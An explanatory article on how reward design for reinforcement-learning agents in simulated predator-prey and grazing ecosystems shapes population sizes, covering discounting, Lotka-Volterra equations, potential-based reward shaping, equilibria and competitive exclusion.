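# How rewards for individual agents change whole populations in simulated ecosystems

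## Agents, rewards and populations in a simulated ecosystem

A simulated ecosystem is a computer model of animals and plants that share a space. Each animal is an agent, a separate unit of the program that moves, eats, breeds and dies. The population of a species is the number of its agents still alive. In older models, programmers wrote the agents' behaviour by hand. More recently, researchers have let agents learn their behaviour from rewards, which are numbers that a designer assigns to events such as eating a plant or escaping a predator.

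The designer sets rewards for individual agents, but those rewards can change whole populations. Suppose that sheep and goats graze the same simulated meadow, and the designer raises the reward that a sheep receives for each mouthful of grass. The goats' reward, the nutrition in the grass and the amount each animal needs all stay the same. The sheep learn to graze harder, which leaves less grass for the goats. The goats then eat too little to replace their dead, and they eventually die out. The question is when a change to one animal's reward affects the rest of an ecosystem in this way, and when it has a different effect or none.

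### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the part of its surroundings that the designer lets it sense, chooses an action, and then receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely.

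Agents can usually observe only a small part of their environment. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for predator-prey ecosystem* (Palak, 2026), simulated sheep see a 3 by 3 square of cells around them and wolves see a 5 by 5 square. Both can also smell and sense their own age, energy and water. A sheep cannot tell how much grass is left in the whole meadow.

The quantity that an agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards over time with later ones discounted:

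G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Kölle, Erpelding and colleagues (2024), in *Aquarium*, trained simulated fish to evade a shark with γ at 0.99. The value of γ matters a good deal for a grazer. If a patch of grass needs 30 steps to regrow, a mouthful 30 steps away counts for 0.74 of a mouthful now when γ is 0.99, but only 0.04 when γ is 0.9, so the agent with the lower γ learns almost as if the patch would never regrow.

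When many agents learn in the same world, the same definitions apply to each, but each agent's reward also depends on what the others do. For example, a wolf may learn where sheep gather, but the sheep may learn to go elsewhere. The world therefore seems to keep changing from each agent's perspective, a problem researchers call non-stationarity. Predators and prey are also only partly opponents, because a wolf gains by catching a sheep but starves if there are no sheep.

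Simulators seldom train every animal separately. Karlsson (2021), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Three-Species Predator-Prey Ecosystem*, trained one policy for deer and another for wolves, while Palak used a single network for both species, with an extra input to identify the species acting. All members of a species therefore follow the same learned rule, and changing "the individual's reward" in practice changes the whole species. Palak froze the policy after training, so no individual sheep learned from its own life, and treated the training as a stand-in for adaptation by the species. Karlsson let the learning continue while the populations rose and fell.

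### One step of the simulation

In a typical time step, each animal observes its surroundings, and its policy picks a move, which costs energy. Prey gain energy by eating grass they reach, and predators gain energy by eating prey they reach. The program removes eaten prey and any animal that has run out of energy. Animals whose energy exceeds a threshold produce offspring, and the grass regrows. PredPreyGrass, an open-source project in which both predators and prey learn, follows this pattern, and each offspring has one parent.

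Mesa's *Wolf-Sheep Predation Model*, a demonstration included with a Python library for agent-based simulation, gives specific numbers for the cycle. Its default world has 400 cells, 100 sheep and 50 wolves. Every animal uses one unit of energy per step. A sheep gains 4 units from a patch of grass, which takes 30 steps to regrow, and a wolf gains 20 units from a sheep. So a sheep has to find a grown patch every four steps on average, and a wolf has to find a sheep every twenty. Breeding is random in the code, although the accompanying summary describes it as dependent on energy. At each step, a surviving sheep has a 4% chance of producing one offspring and a surviving wolf has a 5% chance. The newborn takes half of the parent's energy.

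These settings limit the number of sheep. The 400 patches each take 30 steps to regrow, so they can supply at most about 13 mouthfuls per step, or about 53 units of energy. Each sheep burns one unit per step, so the meadow can support only about 53 sheep in the long run, roughly half the starting number, however well they graze.

The designer sets the physics of the simulated world: how much energy agents use, how much energy food provides, how long food takes to regrow, and the rules of birth and death. Agents cannot change these by learning. In PredPreyGrass, for example, the physics includes the share of the energy in food that reaches the animal eating it, which in nature is often only around 10%. Reward is separate from the physics. Mesa's model has no reward, and its sheep still eat, breed and die while following a hand-written rule (avoid cells with wolves, prefer cells with grass).

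In a learning simulator, the reward acts through the policy, which chooses the animals' moves. Those moves and the simulator's physics determine which animals eat and which starve. Doubling a sheep's reward for eating grass does not add energy to the grass. *Evolution of a Complex Predator-Prey Ecosystem on Large-scale Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yamada, Shawe-Taylor and Fountas, 2020) includes a version with mating, in which predators and prey both receive +4 for producing offspring. Without that reward, two animals close to each other would still breed with the same probability, but they would have less to gain by learning to approach each other. The release of *PredPreyGrass* in CoMSES, an online library of models, rewards only reproduction.

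| Simulator | Some of the physics | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mesa | Fixed chance of breeding per step; death when energy runs out | None |
| PredPreyGrass | Breeding above an energy threshold; death at zero energy | Reproduction only, in release 1.0.0 |
| Palak | Death at zero energy, at zero water or at a maximum age | One point per step alive, or a score for energy and water |
| Karlsson | Running burns energy eight times as fast as standing still; fixed chance of breeding per step | Change in a "happiness" score based on energy and smells; −5 for dying |
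| Yamada and colleagues, mating version | Predators can starve, prey cannot; nearby pairs breed with a set probability | Predator: +1 per capture; prey: −1 on capture; both: +4 per offspring |
| Kölle and colleagues | Prey can multiply after surviving a set time, up to a cap; predators can starve | Predator: fixed sum per catch; prey: a sum per step alive and a penalty on capture |

None of these simulators has two species of grazer, so none can show sheep displacing goats, but Palak did run a relevant comparison by changing the reward while keeping the physics the same. One group of models learned from a reward of one point per step alive. The other learned from a "homeostatic" reward, which depends on the body's internal state. Energy and water each earned 2(x/0.8) − (x/0.8)², where x is the level of that store, up to a level of 0.8, and 1 above it. Filling a store from empty to 0.4 raises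 the reward by 0.75, while filling it from 0.4 to 0.8 adds only 0.25, so the neediest animals have the most to gain from eating or drinking.

Palak then measured how many steps passed before either species died out, up to a limit of 4,000. The homeostatic models seemed to learn sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08 on the main test, 0.38 on a second), and five trained models per reward are too few to confirm or rule out an effect. The measure also covers only how long both species survive, so two rewards could score the same while leaving very different numbers of sheep and wolves.

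### The Lotka-Volterra equations

For the numbers themselves, the usual yardstick is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra published independently in the 1920s. The equations leave out individuals, space and learning, and track only two totals:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − my

Here x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those numbers change over time. The constant α is the growth rate of the prey when there are no predators. The attack rate β is how fast one predator catches prey for each prey animal present, so βxy is the total number of prey killed per unit of time. The constant δ is the growth that a predator population gets, per predator, from each prey animal present. The last constant, m, is the death rate of predators when there are no prey. (Most texts write γ for m, but γ already stands for the discount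 factor.)

An equilibrium is a pair of population sizes at which births and deaths balance in both species, so neither population changes. Apart from the one with no animals, these equations have a single equilibrium, at x = m/δ and y = α/β. With α = 0.1, β = 0.002, δ = 0.0005 and m = 0.05 per step, it is 100 prey and 50 predators. The equilibrium number of prey depends only on constants from the predators' equation. Doubling the prey's growth rate α therefore raises the equilibrium number of predators to 100 but leaves the number of prey at 100, because the additional predators eat the additional prey that are born.

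Away from the equilibrium, the populations oscillate. With 150 prey and 50 predators, prey births and kills cancel out at 15 each per step, but the predators gain 3.75 per step and lose only 2.5, so they increase. Once there are more than 50 predators, kills exceed births and the prey decline. When the prey fall below 100, predators die faster than they breed, and when the predators fall below 50, the prey recover. Small swings complete a cycle in about 2π/√(αm) steps, or 89 steps with these rates, and the predators peak about a quarter of a cycle after the prey. The swings never die away, and their size depends on the starting numbers. Some other models instead have a limit cycle, a loop that the populations settle into from many different starting numbers.

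*The Ecosystem Path to General AI* (2021) reports population cycles in both of two runs of a world with grass, deer and wolves. Grass increased first, then deer, then wolves. The populations of Karlsson's trained deer and wolves also cycled. When Karlsson ran the same world with animals that moved at random, the grass grew almost to its ceiling of about 1,000 plants, the deer took a long time to increase, and the wolves, which rarely found a deer, never established themselves. Only the animals' policies differed, so the comparison is good evidence that behaviour affects population sizes, which is half of the chain from reward to population. It doesn't show how much a modest change of reward would do, because moving at random is about as far from trained behaviour as an agent can get.

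A cycle is weaker evidence that the equations describe a simulation. In the equations, each predator's catch is proportional to the number of prey, and the predators' growth rate rises linearly with that number. Karlsson measured both relationships. An individual deer was less likely to be killed by a wolf when deer were numerous, and the wolves' growth rate was roughly constant and negative below about 20 deer, and roughly constant and positive above that.

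Chance also affects population sizes. In four of Karlsson's runs with identical settings and starting numbers, the average peak of the wolf population ranged from 25 to 51. Comparing a single run under an old reward with a single run under a new one therefore can't show whether the reward caused a difference of that size.

### Fixed and changing numbers of agents

Researchers usually test groups of learning agents on games with a fixed number of players, and the standard software is built for such games. PettingZoo, the programming library that Palak and Kölle and colleagues use, must be given the number of agents before training starts. Palak tried two ways around this limit. In the first, known as "black death", a dead animal stays in the program but all its inputs become zero. In the second, a dead animal returns on a random free cell, so the population size never changes. The second method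 trained agents much faster. Their performance levelled off after about 2 million steps, whereas the black-death agents were still improving after 4 million, and this time the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04 and 0.01 on the two tests).

The drawback of this speed is that wolves may learn to hunt as hard as they like, because every eaten sheep reappears and they never run short. Karlsson also trained the animals at constant numbers (100 deer, 50 wolves) and made deaths permanent only afterwards. Kölle and colleagues kept the number of fish constant in all their experiments, so their results cover catches and rewards per fish but not population size.

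When a simulation includes births and deaths, changing the reward can also change how much each species learns. If members of a species share a policy and keep learning during the run, that policy gets more experience as the species grows and less as it shrinks.

The other difference is extinction. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, a population can shrink to a thousandth of an animal and recover, but a simulation counts whole animals, so a population that reaches zero cannot recover. NetLogo's *Wolf Sheep Predation*, the 1997 model on which Mesa's is based, comes with a warning that the classical equations underestimate extinctions in small populations. Its version with wolves, sheep and unlimited grass tends to lose a species eventually, while the version in which grass has to regrow is generally stable.

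Many programmers add new animals to keep species from dying out. Karlsson's program adds one whenever a species falls to zero, as if a stray had wandered in from outside, and Yamada and colleagues added one predator and one prey animal at every step of their mating version. This is reasonable for a study of cycles, but in the meadow with the sheep and the goats it would hide the result. The goats would keep coming back one at a time, so a chart of average numbers would show them as rare when the sheep had in fact driven them out. To find out whether a reward removes a species, an experimenter has to turn off these additions, or at least count how often they were needed.

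## Reward, fitness and population size are different things

An animal's fitness is the number of surviving offspring it can expect to have. The designer sets the animal's rewards but not its fitness. Earning more reward does not necessarily raise an animal's fitness, and higher fitness does not necessarily mean a larger population.

Sheep in Mesa's model have a 4% chance of producing a lamb at each step. In this example, half of all lambs live long enough to breed. A cautious sheep avoids wolves, eats grass every four steps and has a 2% risk of death per step. On average, it lives for 50 steps and has two lambs, one of which survives to breed, so its fitness is 1. A bold sheep grazes where the grass is thickest. It eats twice as often, but its risk of death is 4% per step, so on average it lives for only 25 steps and has one lamb, which gives it a fitness of 0.5.

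Suppose the designer gives one point per mouthful and the discount factor is 0.95. A sheep must be alive to eat future mouthfuls, so the discount factor is multiplied by its probability of survival. The expected return is then 0.25/(1 − 0.95 × 0.98), or 3.6, for the cautious sheep and 0.5/(1 − 0.95 × 0.96), or 5.7, for the bold one. Sheep would learn to be bold, and the flock would halve each generation, at least until the wolves ran short of sheep.

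Fitness can fall while a population grows, because fitness measures the rate of growth rather than the number of animals. A species whose average fitness is 1 holds steady whether it has 50 members or 5,000. Suppose a meadow supports 53 sheep, and average fitness is 2 − N/53 when N sheep are alive. If a storm kills 26 of them, the fitness of the remaining 27 rises to about 1.5, because each has more grass. Over the next three generations the flock grows to 40, 50 and 53, while fitness falls to 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The average return also falls, because the same grass feeds nearly twice as many sheep.

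The rewards that simulators use are at best rough stand-ins for fitness. Neither of Palak's two rewards pays anything for offspring, although breeding success varied widely: in a run of 10,000 steps, most animals left few or no young and a small number left many. The reproduction reward in the CoMSES release of PredPreyGrass comes closer. Even so, it pays at birth, so a newborn that a predator eats on the next step counts as much as one that lives to breed, and discounting makes a late birth worth less than an early one. (Some simulations let the rewards themselves evolve, which ties them to fitness through selection.)

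The size of a reward also means little by itself. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) note in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves the best policy the same. In the meadow with the sheep and the goats, raising the reward per mouthful of grass can change the best way for a sheep to graze only if something else also affects the sheep's reward. Suppose a sheep also loses 15 points when a wolf catches it. At one point per mouthful, the expected return is −0.7 for the cautious sheep and −1.1 for the bold one, so caution is better. At two points per mouthful, the returns are 2.9 and 4.5, so boldness is better.

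Adding a constant to the reward at every step is more likely to change what agents learn than doubling the reward is. Animals in a simulated ecosystem die, so an extra point for every step alive favors policies that keep them alive longer. If they never died, the constant would raise every policy's return equally.

### The predator that never eats

Reward shaping means changing an agent's reward to guide what it learns. Designers use it mostly when the reward that matters is rare. A predator whose only reward is 1.5 points for a kill may wander for thousands of steps before its first kill, and until then it has no reward to learn from. So the designer adds a smaller reward of 0.1 points for every step with prey in view.

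If we ignore hunger and assume the hunt ends with the kill, a predator with a discount factor of 0.95 that keeps prey in view forever earns 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.95² + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2.0. A kill on the next step earns 1.5. Following for n steps and then killing earns 2 − 0.5 × 0.95ⁿ. This grows with n, so the predator always does better to wait, and it learns to trail the prey without eating it.

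If this predator could starve, it would still put off the kill until the last safe step. In an ecosystem where predators breed on the energy from their kills, this delay would tend to reduce the number of predators while each earned more reward. The problem depends on the discount factor, however. Following forever is worth 10 with a discount factor of 0.99, but only 1.0 with a factor of 0.9, at which the predator kills at once.

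Something similar happened in an early experiment with reward shaping, described in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026). In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for progress along the way, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

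### Potential-based shaping

The remedy that Ng and colleagues proposed is to pay for changes in a score. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and every move from a state s to the next state s' adds

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. Over a life of T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

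The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that follows it, and every later score cancels in the same way except the last. What remains is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent has no influence over its starting state, so Φ(s₀) doesn't depend on its policy. If life never ends and the potential stays within fixed limits, the other term shrinks to zero because γ^T does. If life ends, the designer can remove that term by setting the potential of every final state to zero. In both cases, every policy receives the same total shaping, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the best. An agent that moves in a circle may earn shaping on some of its moves, but circling can't increase the total over its whole life.

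For the predator, let Φ be 1 while prey is in view and 0 otherwise, including after the kill. Each step of following now earns 0.95 × 1 − 1 = −0.05, so following forever earns −0.05/(1 − 0.95) = −1. Killing on the next step drops Φ from 1 to 0, which also earns −1, but the kill itself adds 1.5 points, for a total of 0.5. Killing is therefore worth 1.5 more than following, the same as before the designer added any hint. The hint still helps a predator that hasn't found prey, because the step that brings prey into view earns 0.95.

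A designer could easily leave out the γ in the formula and reward the predator with Φ(s') − Φ(s). The predator would then lose nothing by following, but a kill would still subtract 1 point of shaping. With a smaller reward of 0.8 for the kill, killing would be worth −0.2 and the predator would go back to trailing.

The rule about final states matters just as much. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) describes an agent that chooses between two final states, worth 0 and 100 points. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10 respectively and the discount factor is 0.95, the shaped totals are 950 and 109.5, so the agent learns to pick the worthless state.

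In an ecosystem, the final states are deaths. Suppose a sheep's potential is its stored energy, and the program does not reset that potential to zero when a wolf eats the sheep. A sheep that dies on step T with 10 units of energy then receives an extra 0.95^T × 10 points, which is 9.5 points if it dies on its first step and 0.8 if it dies on its fiftieth. The shaping therefore rewards sheep for dying early and with more energy.

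Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from scaling, potential differences are the only additions based on single moves that preserve the best policy in every possible world. Other additions may still preserve it in a particular world. For example, the 0.1 for prey in view is not a potential difference, but with a discount factor of 0.9 it doesn't change the predator's best choice.

### Several learners at once

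When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on the policies of the others. Theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can raise its return by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. The proof builds on the single-agent result. If all the other agents keep their policies, shaping shifts all of one agent's possible returns by the same amount, so its best policy stays the same. This holds for each agent, however many have shaped rewards.

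*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) gives the converse result for games in which players' interests partly conflict, as those of wolves and sheep do. Additions to the reward that lack the potential form may change the equilibria in at least one world. A prosocial reward, which includes a share of what other agents receive, generally lacks that form and so can create a different game.

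*ARMS* (2026), a method that designs shaping rewards automatically, relies on a broader condition. An agent's new reward preserves the equilibria if it ranks all possible sequences of events in the same order as the old reward when the other agents' policies are fixed. The proof assumes a deterministic environment, so it doesn't cover simulators with random births.

A potential can change which equilibrium the agents reach, even though it leaves the set of equilibria the same. An agent that stores its estimates of future return in a table learns with a potential exactly as it would without one if its estimates had started higher by Φ(s). Eric Wiewiora proved this for a single learner in 2003, and Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several. A potential therefore changes what the agents try early on, and in Devlin and Kudenko's experiments it could change the joint policy they settled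 on.

In a small game that Craig Boutilier published in 1999, and that Grześ also uses, two wolves hunt as a pair, and the lead wolf chooses between rabbits and a deer. Rabbits earn each wolf 9 points. If they hunt the deer, they kill it and earn 10 each only if both attack from the same side. Otherwise, each loses 10. While both pick sides at random, a deer hunt earns 0 on average, so wolves that learn from early experience will tend to settle on rabbits. A high potential for facing a deer works like an optimistic first estimate, so the wolves keep trying deer for longer and may come to agree on a side.

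Both outcomes are equilibria of the original game. The rabbit hunt is an equilibrium because the lead wolf gains nothing by switching to deer as long as its partner is equally likely to choose either side. The wolves' returns differ by only one point between the two equilibria, but the choice of equilibrium determines whether they eat rabbits or deer.

### Does the guarantee protect a population?

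Devlin and Kudenko's theorem applies to games with a fixed set of players, but an ecosystem keeps gaining and losing animals. A programmer can handle this by reserving a place for every animal that could ever live and treating empty places as players with no choices. The sums then cancel within each life, provided the potential is zero at death.

The theorem is harder to apply when the sheep share a policy. It is about one sheep changing its behaviour while the rest of the flock behaves as before, but training a shared policy usually changes the whole flock at once. The shaping still cancels for every sheep, but the trained policy need not be an equilibrium among individual sheep.

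The guarantee also has a version for very large populations, in which each agent responds to the distribution of the others rather than to particular individuals. According to *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2021), the potential may then depend on that distribution as well as on the agent's own state. A designer could therefore make a sheep's potential depend on the share of the flock in each part of the meadow. However, the distribution doesn't include the total number of sheep, because its shares always add up to one. If half the sheep in every part of the meadow died, the shares would stay the same.

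The guarantee is also of little use unless the learners reach an equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko write that separate learners will reach one given enough time, although not necessarily the best one. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, is much less optimistic and cites theorems that rule out general convergence to a Nash equilibrium when each agent learns without regard to the others' rewards. The single-agent theory is exact only while the other agents keep their policies fixed. Garrido-Merchán's more cautious view seems right for simulated ecosystems, where predators and prey keep learning against each other.

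A species can die out during training even when learning would eventually reach an equilibrium. For example, if shaping helps wolves learn to hunt before the sheep have learned to escape, the wolves could kill every sheep before learning reaches the equilibrium. As Bahrpeyma points out, the theorems determine which policies are best, but not what a learner does in a limited time.

Finally, the definition of an equilibrium compares only each agent's own returns, not population sizes. If a game has several equilibria, as the wolves' game does, they can lead to very different numbers of each species, and shaping can move the learners from one to another without violating the theorem. Shaping leaves the eventual populations the same on average if the game has only one equilibrium and the learners reach it before any species dies out, because the same policies under the same physics produce the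 same average births and deaths. Researchers are unlikely to know in advance that a simulated ecosystem meets those conditions.

### The size and form of a reward in practice

*Rewards scaling in PredPreyGrass MARL* compares two reward sizes in a version of PredPreyGrass where reproduction is again the only source of reward. The project trained one set of agents with a reproduction reward of 1 and another with a reward of 10, then ran both under identical conditions. Agents trained with a reward of 1 often failed to maintain their populations, and the runs ended early. Those trained with a reward of 10 persisted, and agents with different speeds coexisted.

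Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policies and the Nash equilibria unchanged, so any real difference must come from the learning. According to the project page, the difference arises because PPO, the training algorithm, normalises and clips rewards, so small rewards produce only tiny updates. That explanation is doubtful, because full normalisation would cancel the factor of ten. A more likely cause is some part of the algorithm that does not scale with the reward, such as the bonus that many versions of PPO give for varied actions. A reproduction reward of 10 counts ten times as much against a fixed bonus as a reward of 1 does.

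The evidence is weak either way. The source is an informal page that doesn't report the number of training runs or any statistics, so the difference between the two sets of agents could be due to chance. The project also changed the rewards of both species together, so the comparison can't show how changing one species' reward affects the other. Still, an effect of this kind is plausible. Bahrpeyma cites 2025 experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to a potential measurably improved learning in neural networks, although in theory it should make no difference.

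Palak compared different forms of reward. The homeostatic reward replaces the survival reward rather than adding a potential difference to it, and the two can rank lives differently. Without discounting, an agent that lives 120 steps with both stores at 0.4 earns 120 points under the survival reward and 180 under the homeostatic reward. An agent that lives 100 steps with both stores at 0.8 earns 100 and 200. The longer, hungrier life therefore scores higher under the survival reward but lower under the homeostatic one.

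Even so, the two rewards did not differ significantly in that experiment. Palak suggests that the survival reward may already be a strong enough signal in such a simple world. A significant result was also hard to get with only five models per reward. The ten results can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.008, and a p-value below 0.05 would have required the two groups to overlap very little.

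In theory, multiplying the reward by ten changes nothing, but populations persisted instead of collapsing when it was done. Replacing the reward, which the theory doesn't cover, had no clear effect. Neither study is strong, but both are a reason not to predict what populations will do from the theoretical guarantee alone.

### When return sets the size of a population

In most simulators, reward affects births and deaths only through behaviour. *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2019) links reward to births and deaths directly. The method is named after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that populations grow when incomes rise. The DeepMind team wanted better learning algorithms and was not trying to model nature.

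The animals live on separate islands, each a copy of the same game, and all members of a species share one policy network. After every episode, the program calculates the species' average return φ(i) on each island i, then moves more of the species to the islands where its return was higher. A correction of strength η keeps some animals on the islands with lower returns. If the returns stayed constant, the share of the species on island i would settle at a value proportional to exp(φ(i)/η).

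The size of rewards therefore matters here even when behaviour stays the same. If two islands have average returns of 2 and 1, and η is 1, the better island ends up with 73% of the species. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the returns become 20 and 10, and the better island's share rises to more than 99.99%.

Leibo and colleagues use "fitness" to mean an animal's total reward in an episode. This differs from biological fitness because the animals have no offspring. The researchers also kept the total number of individuals in each species constant to limit the amount of computation. A species can therefore grow on one island only by shrinking on others, which is closer to migration than to population growth, and no reward could drive a species extinct across all the islands.

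One of their experiments shows that population size can affect what individuals learn. In a game called Clamity, young clams swim until they choose to settle. Once settled, they can't move again, and they earn reward by filtering food. Rich patches lie more than ten steps from the start, but clams get no food while swimming. Clams trained alone learned to settle at once, and even an added reward for curiosity did not reliably get them to the patches. On crowded islands, clams that settled next to each other earned nothing, so they learned to swim further out and found the patches. When the researchers tested one of these clams alone, it still swam to a patch.

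Crowding seems to be the main reason the clams found the patches. Clams kept at a constant 32 per island, close to the number that most of the variable populations had converged on, also found them, though apparently less consistently. These clams later went back to settling early.

In a second game, Allelopathy, animals can earn higher returns without reaching a larger population, even though returns drive population size. The animals eat two types of shrub, each of which slows the growth of the other, and they earn more by eating the same type repeatedly. A specialist in one type therefore helps specialists in the other. Runs with four species, each with its own network, reached the same population size on their fullest islands as runs with a single species, but each animal earned more in the four-species runs.

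That is possible because the program responds to differences in return between islands. If every island improves by the same amount, no animals move.

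## How a reward for one species can displace another that eats the same food

Ecologists call it exploitation competition when sheep harm goats only by eating the grass that the goats need. Whether the goats survive a change to the sheep's reward depends mainly on how little grass each species can live on.

### Two grazers and one meadow

The standard model has one equation for the food and one for each species:

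dR/dt = rR(1 − R/K) − a₁RN₁ − a₂RN₂

dN₁/dt = N₁(ea₁R − m)

dN₂/dt = N₂(ea₂R − m)

R is the amount of grass, N₁ the number of sheep and N₂ the number of goats. Sparse grass grows at the rate r, and growth stops at K, the most grass the meadow can hold. The attack rates a₁ and a₂ correspond to β in the Lotka-Volterra equations. Each unit of grass eaten adds e new animals, and m is the death rate.

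A species' births balance its deaths when eaR = m. Its break-even food level is therefore

R* = m/(ea)

With r = 1, K = 100, e = 0.1, m = 0.1 and an attack rate of 0.02 for both species, both have an R* of 50. Grass at that level regrows by 25 units per unit of time, and each animal eats 0.02 × 50 = 1 unit, so the meadow supports 25 animals in any mix, such as 20 sheep and 5 goats. If a few goats die by accident, the equations don't restore the old mix.

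Suppose the designer shapes the sheep's reward and the sheep learn to graze better, which raises a₁ to 0.025. Their R* falls to 40. If the meadow starts with equal numbers of sheep and goats, the grass drops to about 44 within a few units of time. The sheep population then grows by 0.9% per unit of time and the goat population shrinks by 1.25%. As the sheep multiply, the grass settles at 40, where the goat population shrinks by 2% per unit of time and halves about every 35 units. After about 150 units of time only one goat is left, even though the designer never rewarded sheep for harming goats.

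The meadow ends up with 24 sheep, one fewer than before (a later section explains this loss). Each eats 0.025 × 40 = 1 unit of grass, as much as before. The effect of the new reward shows up in the grass and in the goats, which get only 0.8 units each. A researcher who compared only how much each sheep ate at the start and at the end would wrongly conclude that the reward had no effect.

### Why the lowest break-even level wins

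The outcome doesn't depend on the grass settling down first. Dividing each species' growth rate by its attack rate gives eR − m/a₁ for the sheep and eR − m/a₂ for the goats. The difference between the two no longer contains R, so

(ln N₁)/a₁ − (ln N₂)/a₂

rises at the constant rate m(1/a₂ − 1/a₁), however much grass there is. With the numbers above, 40 ln N₁ − 50 ln N₂ rises by exactly 1 per unit of time. The sheep can't increase forever on a limited meadow, so the number of goats has to keep falling.

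*Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems* (2018) recounts that Vito Volterra showed in 1928 that one of two species on a single resource must die out unless both have exactly the same ratio of hunting rate to death rate. Hardin (1960) wrote about the general claim in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, and ecologists often state it as "complete competitors cannot coexist". David Tilman's work around 1980 added the prediction that the species with the lowest R* wins.

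The rule also holds for other kinds of food supply. In an example from *Week 12*, a university course page, food flows in at a steady rate and two consumers differ only in their attack rates, which are 0.4 and 0.6. The one with the lower rate dies out. In a simulation of Tilman's model in *Competition for resources*, the better competitor displaces the other even when it starts with only a few members and the other has a large population.

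How well the rule describes real species is less clear. Ju and DeAngelis (2008), in *The R\*, rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem*, note that nearly all of its considerable empirical support comes from microbes and other plankton. A few months after Hardin's article, Cole (1960) objected in *Competitive Exclusion* that the principle as usually stated had little justification, and that a "trite maxim" could lead people to neglect important evidence. A gram of tropical rainforest soil can contain thousands of distinct microbial genomes, which is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the principle.

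A simulated meadow fits the assumptions much better, because the programmer can make two species identical in every respect but one. In *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, Stevenson (2022) simulated animals that follow fixed rules and do not learn. They foraged on a grid of 2,500 cells, and the species differed only in how readily they bred. When otherwise able to breed, residents had a 1 in 80 chance of doing so, and invaders had a 1 in 10 or a 1 in 15 chance. Ten invaders entered a population of 100 residents. In a constant environment, the residents died out in all twenty runs, after an average of 654 generations against the faster-breeding invaders and 1,223 against the slower ones.

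That is good evidence that displacement occurs among individual animals subject to chance, not only in smooth equations. But Stevenson changed a breeding rule, which is part of the physics, whereas a designer who changes a reward has to rely on learning to produce the advantage.

### From the reward to the goats

A reward for one species can displace a competitor through a series of steps, any of which can fail. The reward changes the species' policy, the new policy raises its attack rate, the higher attack rate lowers the food level, and the lower food level makes the other species decline.

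The new reward may not change the sheep's policy. Doubling the points per mouthful has no effect if mouthfuls are the only source of reward, and potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy. Even a reward that changes the best policy has no effect if the sheep have already learned to graze as well as their bodies and senses allow.

A changed policy may not raise the attack rate. Sheep that earn points for standing near tall grass may stand there without eating, like the predator that trailed its prey. They may also all learn to head for the same patch, where most arrive too late. The attack rate is a sheep's intake divided by the amount of grass, so an experimenter needs to measure both, because intake also depends on how much grass is left.

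A policy that raises a species' attack rate can still lead to its displacement if it also raises its death rate. Suppose that sheep that graze faster watch less for wolves, and their death rate rises from 0.1 to 0.13. Their break-even food level is then 0.13/(0.1 × 0.025) = 52, which is higher than the goats' 50. The goats can keep the grass at 50, where the sheep population shrinks by 0.5% per unit of time and halves about every 139 units. The sheep eventually disappear, even though they graze faster and may earn more reward per step than before.

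A designer can't predict the winner from the attack rate alone, because death rate and energy use also affect R*. In this example, the faster sheep lose their advantage once their death rate reaches 0.125, because a 25% rise in deaths cancels a 25% rise in the attack rate. They also lose it if they burn so much energy that e drops from 0.1 to 0.08, which returns their R* to 50. The bold sheep of the previous section ate twice as often and died twice as fast, so in a model where births depend on food, boldness would leave R* unchanged.

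More efficient grazing may also fail to lower the food level because of how the simulator works. *Evolutionary Dispersal of Ecological Species via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Ahn, 2024) keeps the amount of food in each cell fixed, so eating it does not use it up. A species added to that world could therefore not starve another by grazing more efficiently. Prey do still earn less reward in a crowded cell, because the reward is the food divided by the number of animals there.

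Finally, the goats are displaced only if having less food reduces their numbers. In Yamada and colleagues' simulation with mating, prey can't starve, so a shortage of grass would not kill them. Goats may also survive a shortage if they can eat something else, or if they learn to graze better too.

### What lets both species survive

Making two competitors more alike slows the loss of the weaker one but does not prevent it. If shaping raised the sheep's attack rate only to 0.021, the goats would still die out, but their population would take about 146 time units to halve instead of 35. In *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity*, Chesson calls mechanisms of this kind equalizing. He separates them from stabilizing mechanisms, which make members of a species harm each other more than they harm the other species. Stable coexistence requires stabilizing mechanisms, and the usual test for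 it is whether each species can recover when rare.

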